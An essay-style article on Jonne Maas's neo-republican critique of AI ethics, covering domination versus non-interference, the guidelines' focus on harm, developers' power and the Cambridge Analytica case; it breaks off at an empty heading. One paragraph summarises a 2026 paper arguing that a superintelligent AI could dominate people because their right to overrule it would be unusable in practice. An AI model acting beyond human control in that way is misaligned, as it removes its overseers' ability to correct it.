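# Jonne Maas's neo-republican critique of AI ethics

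## Freedom from interference and freedom from domination

Jonne Maas is a Dutch philosopher of technology who studies the power that the makers of artificial intelligence hold over other people. In "A Neo-Republican Critique of AI Ethics" (*Journal of Responsible Technology*, 2022), she argues that AI ethics concentrates on preventing harm and so overlooks a separate wrong, which is that people live under the power of those who build and deploy AI systems and cannot effectively hold them to account. Her argument relies on the idea of freedom in neo-republicanism, a school of political theory that revives a tradition running from the Roman republic to the American and French revolutions and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. Neo-republicans hold that a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with their choices, whether or not anyone uses that power.

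Maas majored in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam and then studied the philosophy of technology at Twente, according to *Jonne Maas MSc*, her doctoral candidate profile at TU Delft. She took her doctorate at Delft in January 2025, after two research visits to the Australian National University, where she discussed her work with Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the neo-republican idea of freedom. In *Machine learning and power relations*, Maas (2022) argues that the people an AI system affects depend on those who develop and deploy it, and that this dependence gives the developers and deployers power over them. In her critique of the same year, she builds on that analysis and asks why AI ethics has paid so little attention to the matter. "Beyond Participatory AI" (2024), written with Aarón Moreno Inglés, examines whether inviting the public into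 the design of AI systems would correct the imbalance. Her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), reprints all three papers and adds a chapter that reworks her account of domination.

Most of Maas's early examples involve machine learning, in which software derives rules from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. She imagines a bank whose system compares each new loan application with earlier ones. If most earlier applications from a postal code failed, the system learns to reject the next one from there too.

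### The open door and the doorkeeper

Maas opposes the view of freedom as non-interference, on which a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Isaiah Berlin gave this view its standard modern statement in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He called it "negative" freedom and contrasted it with "positive" freedom, or self-mastery. Frank Lovett's entry *Republicanism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an addicted gambler. Nobody forces him to bet, so he has the negative freedom to stop, but he lacks positive freedom as long as he wishes he had no urge to gamble and gambles anyway. Berlin distrusted the positive idea because it allows a government to coerce people in the name of what they "really" want. Maas traces much of AI ethics back to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may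 do as they wish unless they harm others, which belongs on the negative side.

Freedom as non-domination is also negative in a broad sense, since it requires only the absence of a master. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, reaches it through Berlin's disagreement with Thomas Hobbes. For Hobbes, an obstacle takes away a person's freedom only if it blocks the option they prefer. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by coming to like prison. A free choice must therefore leave every door open, including the doors the person has no wish to push. Pettit agrees, but adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes, because the person then goes through them only with his permission.

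The standard illustration is a slave with a kind master. The law lets this master whip his slaves on a whim, but he mostly leaves them alone. On the non-interference view, then, they have a good deal of freedom, and certainly more than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave even becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and staying in his favor. This closely resembles Berlin's contented prisoner, who becomes free by adjusting his own wishes. Anyone who finds the prisoner's case absurd has some reason to find the slave's absurd too. Neo-republicans conclude that the slave is unfree because laws and customs put him at the master's disposal, however well the master treats him.

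Pettit sees the same structure in a marriage where law or custom gives the husband powers that his wife lacks, and in a job where the employer can dismiss the worker at will. Maas describes a wife who needs her husband's permission to see her friends. She cannot plan reliably even in a month when he agrees to everything, because he may change his mind. Maas concludes from such cases that living under uncontrolled power is itself a loss of freedom, whereas such power is usually treated as a cause of lost freedom because it leads to interference later.

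Critics such as Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer doubt that non-domination differs from secure non-interference. They think the slave's position is bad because the master might become cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit replies that an exceptionally kind master would give his slaves all the security anyone could want and would still be their master. The two ideals also recommend different remedies, since improving the master's character could secure non-interference, while non-domination requires reducing his power. The reply is sound, but it depends on a master whose kindness is beyond doubt. People can almost never count on a powerful person's good nature, and when they can't, both ideals call for much the same protections.

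On the non-domination view, a person can also be interfered with and remain free. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she asks for it that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Pettit thinks law can work in a similar way. If citizens share equally in controlling what the state does, its laws interfere with them without making them unfree, whereas on the non-interference view every law reduces freedom, even a law well worth having. Maas compares this kind of control to riding a horse. The rider can leave the reins alone while the horse is going her way, provided that she could turn it if it strayed.

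The cupboard example does not extend easily to the state. Pettit thinks Berlin also assumes that a hindrance subject to my own will is no real hindrance, so the two need not disagree about Andrea. They disagree about whether one citizen among millions controls a tax in anything like the way Andrea controls her key. She can have it back tomorrow, while the taxpayer can vote and complain but may still lose. Maas needs Pettit to be right about this, since she wants public control over technology to count as restoring freedom. But his view implies that a community could regulate its members' lives down to the last detail without dominating anyone, provided the rules were properly made. Hardly anybody there would have anything left to choose. Most people would not want to live there, so interference must matter somewhat in its own right, and neo-republicans have not agreed on how much.

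### Lovett's three conditions

The example of the kind master shows that domination can exist without interference, but it doesn't provide a general test for domination. For that, Maas (2022) uses Lovett's definition. One party dominates another when the weaker party depends on their relationship, the stronger has more power over the weaker than vice versa, and the stronger wields that power arbitrarily.

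Exit costs measure this dependence by what a person thinks they would lose by leaving. Maas considers wives in a patriarchal society. Two women may have equally intrusive husbands, but if one would accept living alone in order to leave and the other would not, the second depends on her husband more. This makes sense, because the first woman really could bring herself to go. But relying on each person's own estimate has an odd result, uncomfortably close to the case of the prisoner who learned to like his cell. A wife who talks herself into not minding a lonely old age becomes less dependent, and by this measure less dominated, even though her husband's powers have not changed.

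Power over someone, in Lovett's sense, is the ability to change what they would otherwise prefer to do, through force, threats, persuasion or manipulation. Maas gives the example of a museum guard who can remove a visitor who wants to continue her tour, while she has no comparable power over him. Not every theorist treats this inequality as a separate condition for domination. MacRae defends doing so in *Does domination require unequal power?*, arguing that leaving it out loses too much of the ordinary idea of domination.

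The guard's superior power does not by itself make him a dominator. If he throws the visitor out for touching a painting, he applies a rule that she knew about. If he throws her out for no reason, she can complain to the manager, who can put the matter right by reprimanding him. The guard's power becomes arbitrary only if the manager does nothing, because the guard can then do as he pleases without consequences. Maas's example describes what the guard actually does, but on neo-republican principles the test is what *would* happen if he did it. If the manager would never act on a complaint, every visitor is exposed to the guard's arbitrary power, even those he treats kindly.

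Even so, a museum visitor has little to lose by leaving, so the guard dominates her only slightly. Domination comes in degrees because each of its three conditions does. It depends on how many alternatives a person has, how much the stronger party can change that person's course, and how many checks there are on the stronger party and how well they work. Pettit's longer list includes how comfortable the powerful person is with intruding. This concedes something to his critics, because if a master's distaste for cruelty reduces his ability to interfere, then kindness has some bearing on domination.

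Pettit asks whether people have the *standing* of free persons, rather than adding all this up choice by choice. People have this standing when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. That requires secure protection of a set of basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and changing one's job, but people with this standing may still differ widely in wealth and influence. Maas adopts the focus on basic liberties in the last chapter of her dissertation, since nobody can hope to escape arbitrary interference in every small matter.

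### Why domination is wrong

Maas follows Lovett in holding that domination obstructs human flourishing, and gives three reasons. A dominant party can extort goods or services, which leaves the weaker party less room to develop and explore their own opportunities. Living under a constant threat of abuse makes people insecure and makes it harder for them to plan their lives. Depending on another's arbitrary will gives people second-class social and political standing, which may weaken their self-respect.

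Not all of these reasons apply to the slave with the kind master. By hypothesis, this master extorts nothing, and a slave who trusted him entirely would feel no insecurity. Only the objection to the slave's inferior standing still applies in full, and Maas relies on it when she compares neo-republicans with Mill. She writes that Mill would also condemn a harmless slaveholder, but because of the harm that might follow, whereas a neo-republican condemns him because master and slave are not political equals.

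Maas also holds that domination is always a moral wrong, however slight. This is hard to accept in the case of parents, who have a great deal of unchecked power over small children, because few people would call that wrong. Neo-republicans usually reply that a good relationship can have a regrettable part. Legal rights for children took some arbitrary power away from parents and left families better off. That shows that less domination is better where possible, but not that any remaining domination is wrong. Lovett's position is more guarded. According to Washington University in St. Louis' summary of his 2010 book, *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, he condemns *unnecessary* domination and asks societies to minimise what they can avoid.

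### When power counts as arbitrary

Nearly everything in this theory depends on the word "arbitrary", and neo-republicans disagree about what it means. They agree that it does not mean "random", because if it did, a slave could become free by learning to predict his master. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled". The disagreement is about what kind of control is enough to keep power from being arbitrary.

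On Lovett's procedural account, power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it, no matter who wrote them. His 2012 paper *What counts as arbitrary power?* presents this account as a departure from the mainstream. Pettit's account is democratic and requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A museum with posted rules and a conscientious manager would meet Lovett's standard, but Pettit would also ask what say the public has over the rules.

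The two accounts differ more sharply in a grimmer case. If a state fixed every slave's hours, rations and punishments by published statute, and enforced the statute strictly against the masters, the masters' power would be largely non-arbitrary by Lovett's standard, and to that extent they would not dominate. Lovett could still condemn the system as unjust on other grounds. But anyone drawn to neo-republicanism by the example of the kind master will find it hard to say that these slaves have escaped domination, when they have no more say over their lives than before. The procedural account is much easier to apply, however, because an inspector can check whether rules exist and are binding without first working out how millions of people might share control.

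In her 2022 critique, Maas quotes Lovett's definition of arbitrary power and judges the museum guard by it. In the final chapter of her dissertation, she sides with Pettit and holds that power is non-arbitrary only if something forces it to track the best interests of the people subject to it. She argues that control by an outside party is not enough. The people subject to the power must control it themselves, because only they can say what their best interests are.

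Maas's conception of freedom combines two demands, that power serve the interests of the people subject to it and that those people control it, but either can be met without the other. A wise regulator might compel a hospital to serve its patients' interests without ever consulting a patient, and patients with full control might choose badly. The demand about interests is harder to defend as a definition of freedom. If power stops being arbitrary whenever it serves people's good, "freedom" becomes another name for whatever is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against such moralised definitions and denies that Pettit ever held one, though it admits that some passages in his 1997 book on republicanism may have suggested it. Maas cites those pages and calls her conception "substantive". The demand for control is easier to defend, and it makes a practical difference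 to her case about AI. A company could meet Lovett's standard by obeying well-enforced rules that somebody else had written, but it would meet Pettit's only if the people its systems affect had some control over those rules.

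## The claim that AI ethics attends to harm and neglects power

Maas's case against AI ethics depends on there being a wrong that people can suffer without coming to any harm. Her 2022 critique moves back and forth between several claims, which can be put in this order:

1. Writers on AI ethics aim above all to prevent harm.
2. They do so because their field draws on Mill's harm principle and, behind it, on freedom as non-interference.
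3. Domination is a wrong, and it can exist where nobody suffers harm.
4. AI ethics therefore misses a wrong, and its calls for accountability stay vague.

If AI ethics considers only harm, and domination can be harmless, then AI ethics misses a wrong. The claim about Mill's influence explains this oversight, but the criticism would hold even if that claim were false. The complaint about accountability needs a further argument, since people can have a narrow idea of what is wrong and still be precise about who must answer for it.

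### Harm in the guidelines

Maas draws most of her evidence from ethical guidelines, the lists of principles for AI that governments, companies and other organisations publish. One of the four principles in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI is the "prevention of harm", which the Commission takes to require protecting human dignity and people's mental and physical integrity. Maas thinks this strongly resembles Mill's principle, but the resemblance is only partial because the Commission includes dignity. The slave of the kind master is physically unhurt and perhaps at ease, but hardly anyone would say that his dignity was intact. A definition of harm that includes damage to dignity therefore covers some of what worries neo-republicans.

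For wider evidence, Maas uses *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena's review of 84 guidelines. She takes the five most common principles in the review and argues that each is meant to prevent or reduce harm. Rosalie Waelen, a philosopher writing at about the same time, examined the same principles and found a concern with power in every one.

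| Principle | Guidelines (of 84) | Maas's reading | Waelen's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Reduces harm | Lets people know and control how AI affects them |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Prevents bias | Protects people from unjust systems of power |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Prevents unintended harm | Protects people from a technology they cannot escape |
| Responsibility | 60 | Deals with potential harm | Guards against abuse of power |
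| Privacy | 47 | Prevents data breaches | Gives people control over their information |

Waelen interprets transparency and privacy as increasing people's power to run their own lives, and justice and responsibility as protecting them from others' power over them. She concludes that AI ethics resembles critical theory, the tradition in which Frankfurt School philosophers studied power in society to free people from it.

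Both readings are selective. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines call for transparency to reduce harm, improve the way people and AI interact, increase trust and support democratic values. Maas quotes the reason about harm and leaves out the one about democracy. Waelen admits that non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm, has a weaker link to power than the other principles. Stopping at the fifth principle also helps Maas's case, because freedom and autonomy come only a little further down the list, appearing in 34 of the 84 guidelines. The list supports both readings about equally well, so it can't show that the guidelines focus on harm at the expense of power.

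Even on Waelen's reading, Maas has grounds for criticism. Some guidelines ask for trustworthy AI, and Waelen explains trust as a relation in which one party has power over another, who need not worry that the first will take advantage. A kind master fits this description, yet neo-republicans hold that he still dominates his slaves. Waelen adds that trust should keep AI from exercising power arbitrarily, but a neo-republican would answer that only control can do this, and that people rely on trust when they lack control. Waelen also grants that AI ethics usually leaves its concern with power implicit, and an organisation that never mentions power in its principles is unlikely to ask whether it has too much.

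Maas allows some exceptions. The Commission's guidelines also include respect for human autonomy, and in 2018 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, proposed a principle of democracy that treats self-determination as a human right. She is more critical of scholars who worry about autonomy. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues warned in 2016 that personalisation algorithms can undermine it, and Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warned in 2019 that automated decisions can restrict it. Maas thinks these warnings still rely on the harm principle, because people lose autonomy only once a system shows them personalised content or makes a decision about them. But this shows only that the scholars are worried about interference, which need not be harmful. Someone may object to a recommendation that does them good because they had no say in it.

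Guidelines are a poor sample of a scholarly field. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) used a better one, annotating 526 papers from 2018 to 2021 from FAccT and AIES, two important conferences on AI ethics. They recorded how concretely each paper dealt with ethics, whether it mentioned that AI affects some groups worse than others, and how explicit it was about this. Maas and Jeroen van den Hoven, her doctoral supervisor, cite the results in a later chapter of the dissertation. The papers were mostly abstract and included too little about their social context, though this improved towards 2021. These results support Maas only in part. Two of the three questions concern unequal harm, so much of the complaint is that researchers wrote too abstractly about who gets hurt, and a field focused on preventing harm should have been more concrete about that.

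### The debt to Mill

The evidence that the focus on harm comes from Mill is circumstantial. Maas observes that liberal democracies tend to favour the negative idea of freedom and that Western scholars, companies and institutions dominate AI ethics, so it would be unsurprising if they brought this idea with them. She does not trace any guideline back to Mill. His principle also differs from the guidelines' principle of non-maleficence, because it concerns when society may restrain a person rather than what a professional should avoid.

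AI ethics more likely took its focus on harm from medicine than from Mill. Medical ethicists have long worked with four principles (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice), and the lists for AI look much like theirs. This origin might even suit Maas's conclusion better than Mill does. A duty to do no harm requires a powerful expert to behave well towards people who depend on him, and a neo-republican would see that as an appeal to the master's kindness. But patients who can refuse treatment also have some control over their doctors, and few people can refuse an algorithm in the same way.

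Maas has since softened her claim about Mill. In her dissertation she acknowledges that scholars dispute the meaning of the harm principle, and that Nadia Urbinati argues it covers relations of arbitrary power. Urbinati's reading is plausible, since Mill's essay *The Subjection of Women* (1869) attacks the legal power of husbands over wives as well as the abuse of that power. If Urbinati is right, following Mill closely would have led AI ethicists to the question of power, and their mistake was to take too little from him. Maas replies only that Mill's concern is still harm.

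### Wrongs without harm

Whether domination can be harmless depends on what counts as harm, and Maas has used two definitions. In 2022 she followed Mill in defining it as an action that injures other people's rightful interests. In 2025 she describes it as interference from which a person experiences negative consequences, mental or physical. Under the earlier definition, a liberal could say that everyone has a rightful interest in not having a master, so even a kind slaveholder harms his slaves. The later definition rules this out, but it also weakens some of her evidence that AI ethics focuses on harm. If a company leaks its customers' data and nobody ever misuses it or finds out, the customers experience no consequences, but privacy principles still forbid the leak. Those principles therefore forbid more than harm, and AI ethics is less preoccupied with harm than she claims.

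Carter and Kramer, who defend the view of freedom as non-interference, gave a more technical answer in essays published in 2008. They argue that probable interference also reduces freedom, and they consider how likely other people are to prevent each combination of actions. A slave may be able to speak his mind, and he may be able to avoid a whipping, but if he probably can't do both, he has lost some freedom even on a day when nobody interferes with him.

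This answer covers more cases than neo-republicans tend to admit. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) describes a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices might give the surprise away. Hamilton thinks an analysis based on negative liberty would overlook the man's unfreedom, since nobody has interfered with him. But the man can't both shop in the ordinary way and be sure of keeping his secret. Carter and Kramer would count that as a lost combination, without using the idea of domination. Hamilton mentions both philosophers in passing but does not answer them.

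The two views disagree when punishment is very unlikely. If one master would punish defiance nine times in ten and another once in a thousand, Carter and Kramer must say that the second master's slave is much freer, and that his loss of freedom approaches zero as punishment becomes less likely. Maas relies here on the slave's unequal standing, and quotes Pettit's remark that liberals may have wanted to reduce risk, but did not want to reduce "exposure to the power of another".

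A comparison with an ordinary citizen shows why the reply is good. If a citizen has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being beaten by a stranger, and a slave has the same chance of being beaten by his master, the slave's position is still worse. The stranger would be committing a crime, and the citizen could call the police, whereas the master would be exercising a right. Since the two are equally likely to be beaten, something other than the likelihood of harm must be wrong with the slave's position.

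A slave's lower standing doesn't prove that he lacks *freedom*. Carter and Kramer could agree that slavery degrades people but treat this as a matter of equality. Maas's criticism of AI ethics would still hold, because it requires only a wrong distinct from harm, whether or not that wrong is a loss of freedom. The objection is more serious for the larger proposal in her dissertation, that digital societies should adopt a new conception of freedom. The appeal to standing also makes the argument harder to apply to AI. A slave has a lower rank by law, while a loan applicant and the people who built the bank's software are equal citizens. Maas has to show that depending on the software lowers the applicant's standing in some comparable way, even though the applicant's legal rank is unchanged.

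### Vague accountability

Many guidelines ask for accountability, and Maas is right that they leave its meaning unclear. She notes that the Commission's 2019 guidelines call for audits but offer few concrete recommendations for design. She blames this partly on the focus on harm, but regulators of aircraft and medicines also aim to prevent harm, and they have detailed rules about who must test what and who must report to whom. AI guidelines may be vague because companies risk less by endorsing vague principles than precise ones, and because in 2019 there was no established way to audit a system whose own developers could not fully explain its results.

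Maas presents her paper as a different starting point and leaves the design of non-dominating accountability to later work. A concern with harm leaves open whether a company must answer to outsiders, since it could prevent a great deal of harm while answering only to its own compliance department. From Maas's starting point, the company can't stop dominating people unless someone outside it can hold it to account.

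### The two waves of AI ethics

In 2025, Maas narrowed her charge, saying that she had aimed it mainly at the first of two "waves" in AI ethics, a division her dissertation adopts from Frank Pasquale. First-wave researchers try to improve AI systems through guidelines, company pledges and technical methods for making a system fairer or easier to explain. Second-wave researchers ask whether a system should exist at all, and who should decide that and govern it.

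This concession was overdue, because Maas already knew in 2022 that others were writing about power. In her critique, she cites Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) and an article by Pratyusha Kalluri, among others, and objects that such accounts either do not explain how power works between the people involved or do not say why it is wrong. She begins her companion paper of the same year, *Machine learning and power relations*, by noting "an increased focus" on power in AI ethics. "Neglect" was therefore too strong a word even then. The better complaint is that writers on power lacked a theory of when it wrongs people.

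Maas separately objects that second-wave writers look mainly at power over marginalised groups. These groups suffer most from faulty systems and have least say in them, so she supports the effort to give them a voice. But the makers of a system have power over everyone whose life it affects, including those it treats well. Anyone who looks for domination only among people who have been harmed will miss those whom the powerful have so far left alone. This is the most distinctive part of her charge, and it follows directly from the example of the kind master. Activists with little time and money may still reasonably begin with those who abuse their power.

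Mühlhoff (2025) makes the same charge in *The Ethics of AI*, writing that the traditional view of AI ethics as a branch of applied ethics "largely ignores the dimension of power". Unlike Maas, he blames a liberal fixation on the individual moral agent, and in the closing chapter, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, he draws on Marx, feminism and postcolonial studies rather than Pettit. His criticism suggests that mainstream applied work had changed little by 2025. But he leads a university research group on the ethics of AI, so his book also suggests that the field now has room for people who study power.

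Neo-republican work in particular has become common. Coeckelbergh (2024) draws on the republican tradition to criticise a "democracy deficit" in AI governance, where officials and experts treat political questions as technical ones. Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, asks who wields arbitrary power over digital platforms and starts from Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, which let him suspend users and rewrite the platform's rules without having to consider their interests. Even Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024), now complains that people confine the discussion of domination largely to online platforms, rather than that they ignore it.

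*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test to a superintelligent AI and argues that the usual republican remedies no longer constrain the power they are meant to check. A legislature can rein in an independent central bank by changing its mandate, because legislators understand well enough what the bank is doing. But a formal right to overrule a vastly more capable system is worth little if nobody can use it in practice. In this argument the AI itself dominates, whereas Maas worries about the people who make and deploy it.

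Her charge therefore applies much better to the guidelines and technical work of the first wave than to AI ethics as a whole. Even for the first wave, she supports it with a selective reading of one review.

### Predecessors and reception

Before Maas, Rochel and Evéquoz (2020) used Pettit's neo-republican idea of freedom to work out the responsibilities of AI engineers. Their article in *AI & Society*, *Getting into the engine room*, follows engineers as they prepare the data, choose and configure the algorithms, and adjust the system in light of early results. Rochel and Evéquoz argue that choices at these stages that look purely technical need a justification, because other people will be at the mercy of them.

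Their proposal is more modest than hers. They claim only that republicanism yields useful recommendations, not that it is the best approach, and they set aside AI's wider effects on justice. They also count professional codes and companies' internal measures among the possible safeguards, whereas Maas distrusts safeguards that leave developers to check themselves.

Few works have responded directly to Maas's paper. The PhilArchive entry for *A Neo-Republican Critique of AI ethics* (2022) lists two works that cite it, though such lists are seldom complete. One is Maas's companion paper. The other is "Design for values and conceptual engineering" (2023) by Herman Veluwenkamp and Van den Hoven, both of whom have written papers with her. In their joint chapter, Maas and Van den Hoven use the critique to illustrate a subtle kind of political naivety, in which designers build one conception of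 a value into a system without considering its rivals. Hamilton surveyed republican work on AI three years after the critique appeared and does not cite it. No published rebuttal is known. Carter and Kramer criticized Pettit fourteen years before the paper appeared, and Waelen developed her reading of the guidelines independently.

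## Whether AI developers dominate the people their systems affect

Maas argues that a bank's new software lowers a loan applicant's standing, though not her legal rank, by making her depend on people she can hardly hold to account. Maas concludes that there is a "potential for domination".

### From dependence to power

Maas takes her account of power from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. In his account, a person, X, has a goal but lacks the skill, resources or opportunity to reach it. X depends on Y when X needs Y's action or resource to reach that goal. Y can then choose whether to let X reach it, and this ability is Y's power over X.

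In the bank example, the applicant wants a loan and needs approval, which the bank can give and she cannot, so the bank has power over her. The bank relies on software whose results depend on the managers who ordered it, the programmers who designed it and whoever decided how many errors were acceptable. The applicant therefore depends on all of them through the software. Maas counts her among the affected because the system assesses her directly. Her family may also suffer if the bank turns her down, but only indirectly.

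Castelfranchi's definition is so broad that applicants also have power over the bank, since it needs borrowers to make money. Maas moves quickly from dependence to a one-sided relation, but the relation is one-sided because the bank can easily replace any one applicant. Losing one applicant among thousands hardly affects the bank, while an applicant whom every bank rejects cannot buy a house.

Refusing to help someone is also different from interfering with them. A bank that turns down an application doesn't change the applicant's situation. In her dissertation, Maas addresses this by counting it as interference when someone could provide the means to another person's goal and chooses not to. By that definition, a stranger who declines to lend me money interferes with me, which is hard to believe. The definition is more plausible for healthcare or public benefits, because people have a claim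 to them and can't get them elsewhere. Her later focus on core AI systems therefore strengthens her argument.

### From power to domination

The bank's power becomes domination only if it is arbitrary, and Maas gives two reasons why machine learning tends to make it so. First, a system that learns its own rules may behave in ways its makers did not foresee, so it can seem unfair to blame any of them for the result. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap", a term from a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias. Second, the systems are opaque. Even experts often cannot trace how a system got from an application to a rejection, so they cannot say which design decision was at fault.

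A bank whose system rejects an applicant because of her postal code is judging her on her neighbours' records, and if the bank adds her rejection to the training data, the next applicant from her street will have an even worse chance. Maas thinks a neo-republican could accept statistical judgements like this if the applicant had an effective way to challenge them. But the applicant doesn't know that her postal code was the reason, and perhaps nobody at the bank knows either.

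Opacity supports Maas's conclusion better than the responsibility gap does. The law can hold a bank liable for its software without finding anyone at fault, much as it makes manufacturers pay for defective products. Maas partly concedes this when she says that there would be some accountability if the bank made one person responsible for everything the system did. Opacity is harder to overcome, because an applicant who cannot learn why the bank rejected her cannot tell whether she has grounds for complaint.

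Human loan officers can be opaque too, and some republicans think software could improve on them. Hamilton discusses "Rule by Automation" (2022), in which Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will. It also leaves officials less discretion and is unaffected by hunger, pride or mood. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials and be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may simply transmit its creators' will. Their view is therefore close to Maas's. Both make domination depend on who controls the people behind the software, so automation could reduce domination or increase it.

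The severity of the domination depends on the same three factors as in Maas's museum example. An applicant depends more on a bank if it is the only one available, a rejection matters more to someone who needs the loan to support a family than to someone who wants spare cash, and the bank's power is less arbitrary if somebody must answer for the system's results.

The applicant may have less choice than the number of banks suggests. If several banks buy the same scoring software, she may get the same answer from all of them, and the company that made the software will have more power over her than any single bank.

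### Who holds the power

So many people help to make an AI system that each person's influence may be negligible. Maas raises this objection herself and replies that we should not isolate individuals, because all the contributors together exercise power. This reply works for organisations, but not for everyone whose work ends up in the software, such as volunteers who wrote a piece of open-source code years earlier. Drivers who together cause a traffic jam make a commuter late, but they do not dominate her, because they have no common will and none of them could decide to let her through. A bank is different because it has managers and procedures through which it can adopt a policy, change it or make an exception.

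Maas gives a better answer in the conclusion of her dissertation. She says that people who mine minerals for chips and poorly paid workers who label data are not among the shapers who dominate, because they have no meaningful say in whether anyone builds or deploys the system. By that test, many programmers would not count as dominating either. The people who dominate are mainly executives, senior managers and public officials, so the word "developers" is somewhat misleading.

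### Power over unpredictable systems

Maas needs opacity to show that the shapers are hard to hold to account, but it also creates a difficulty for her argument. The less the shapers can predict a system's results, the less those results seem to express their will. Pettit, in a passage Hamilton quotes, describes interference as a "more or less intentional" attempt to worsen someone's choices, and a rejection that nobody intended or foresaw does not obviously fit that description.

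Maas answers in a footnote to her dissertation that some consequences will always be unintended, but whether the system should exist "remains a deliberate choice by the shapers". This seems right. A master who rolls dice each morning to decide which slave to whip can't predict the result, but he chose the dice and can stop using them whenever he likes, so the slaves are as much in his power as before. A bank that can switch off or overrule its software is in the same position. A developer who has sold the software and can no longer change it has less power than the bank, although both helped to cause the rejection.

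The answer also makes opacity less important. If the wrong is an unchecked decision to release a system, a perfectly transparent system could involve the same wrong. Maas accepts something like this in a short 2024 conference paper, where she points out that a dictator who explains exactly when and why he will interfere is still a dictator.

### What "potential for domination" means

Domination already depends on what someone *could* do, so a "potential" for domination sounds like a possibility of a possibility. Maas explains the phrase by saying that domination comes in degrees and depends on her three factors. But someone who is slightly dominated is still actually dominated, rather than potentially dominated.

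Being "at risk" of domination could mean that some machine learning systems come with enough alternatives and accountability to avoid domination and others do not. That claim is sensible but modest, and it requires examining particular systems. The phrase could also refer to power that someone may acquire later. For example, a town with five banks may one day have only one, and the residents would then depend on that bank in a way they don't now. The dissertation does not settle which meaning is intended, since it describes all members of digital societies as "at risk" of domination in one place and as dominated in others.

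### Cambridge Analytica

The main case study in Maas's 2022 critique is the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. A quiz app had collected data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles, many of them belonging to friends of the people who took the quiz. Cambridge Analytica used the data in its work on the 2016 American presidential election. When this came out in 2018, most critics complained about privacy and manipulation. Maas thinks there was a further wrong, because Facebook's interference was unaccountable. She gives three reasons:

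1. Users could not punish Facebook by leaving. A social network is useful only if other people are on it, so each user would have had to persuade many others to move too.
2. Users did not know about the profiling and had not consented to it, so they could not object.
3. Automated targeting moved campaigning out of public view. Residents can protest against a poster in their neighbourhood or send a canvasser away, but they can hardly contest an advertisement if they don't know why they are seeing it or what their neighbours see.

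Her account needs some correction. An outside researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, built the app and passed on the data, and Cambridge Analytica did the profiling. Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends. This fits a theory of domination well enough, since Facebook set the terms on which outsiders could reach its users, but "Facebook interfered" is a loose description of what happened.

Maas also notes that people often link the scandal to the Brexit referendum, and Hamilton goes further, writing that Cambridge Analytica swayed results in Great Britain. But the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, concluded in 2020 that the company had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. The confusion may come partly from AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had worked for Cambridge Analytica's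 parent company. Four pro-Brexit groups paid AggregateIQ £3.5 million.

Maas dismisses fines as a form of accountability because they would leave Facebook's monopoly intact. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion and imposed new oversight of its privacy decisions. These measures did not make it easier for users to leave, but dependence and arbitrariness are separate conditions of domination, and a large enough penalty can reduce arbitrariness even if users remain dependent. Maas has a stronger case on timing, because the fine came three years after the election and only after journalists had told users what had happened to their data.

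One of the two objections Maas considers is that nobody has shown that the targeting changed any votes. She replies that a person who shoots at someone and misses has still done wrong, and that Cambridge Analytica should never have been able to try. But the comparison holds only if the targeting could have worked, as a loaded gun could. If it could not, Cambridge Analytica lacked the power to change people's political choices and so could not dominate them in this respect. The British regulator found that the company's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained its models, and that some of the company's own staff were sceptical. The objection therefore somewhat weakens the claim about political manipulation. It doesn't affect the claim about data, because Facebook plainly had the power to expose its users' information, whatever anyone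 did with it afterwards.

The other objection is that people can stop using Facebook. Maas asks the reader to imagine a society where men who assault women go unpunished, so women stay at home. Each woman can avoid assault by staying in, but she should be able to stay in because she prefers to, without having to consider her safety. Similarly, a person should be able to leave Facebook because she doesn't care for it, rather than to protect her rights. Hamilton adds that leaving would achieve little. Google collects data through email and online documents that many people need for work, and people who quit social media still live under politicians whom its users helped to elect.

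The comparison shows that being able to leave does not make power harmless if people have to give something up to do so, but it doesn't show that they give up much. Maas now thinks people can avoid Facebook and Google and still function "reasonably well", whereas nobody can opt out of the courts, healthcare or the benefits system. That is a good reason to look for domination in those institutions instead.

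### The mugger and the benefits office

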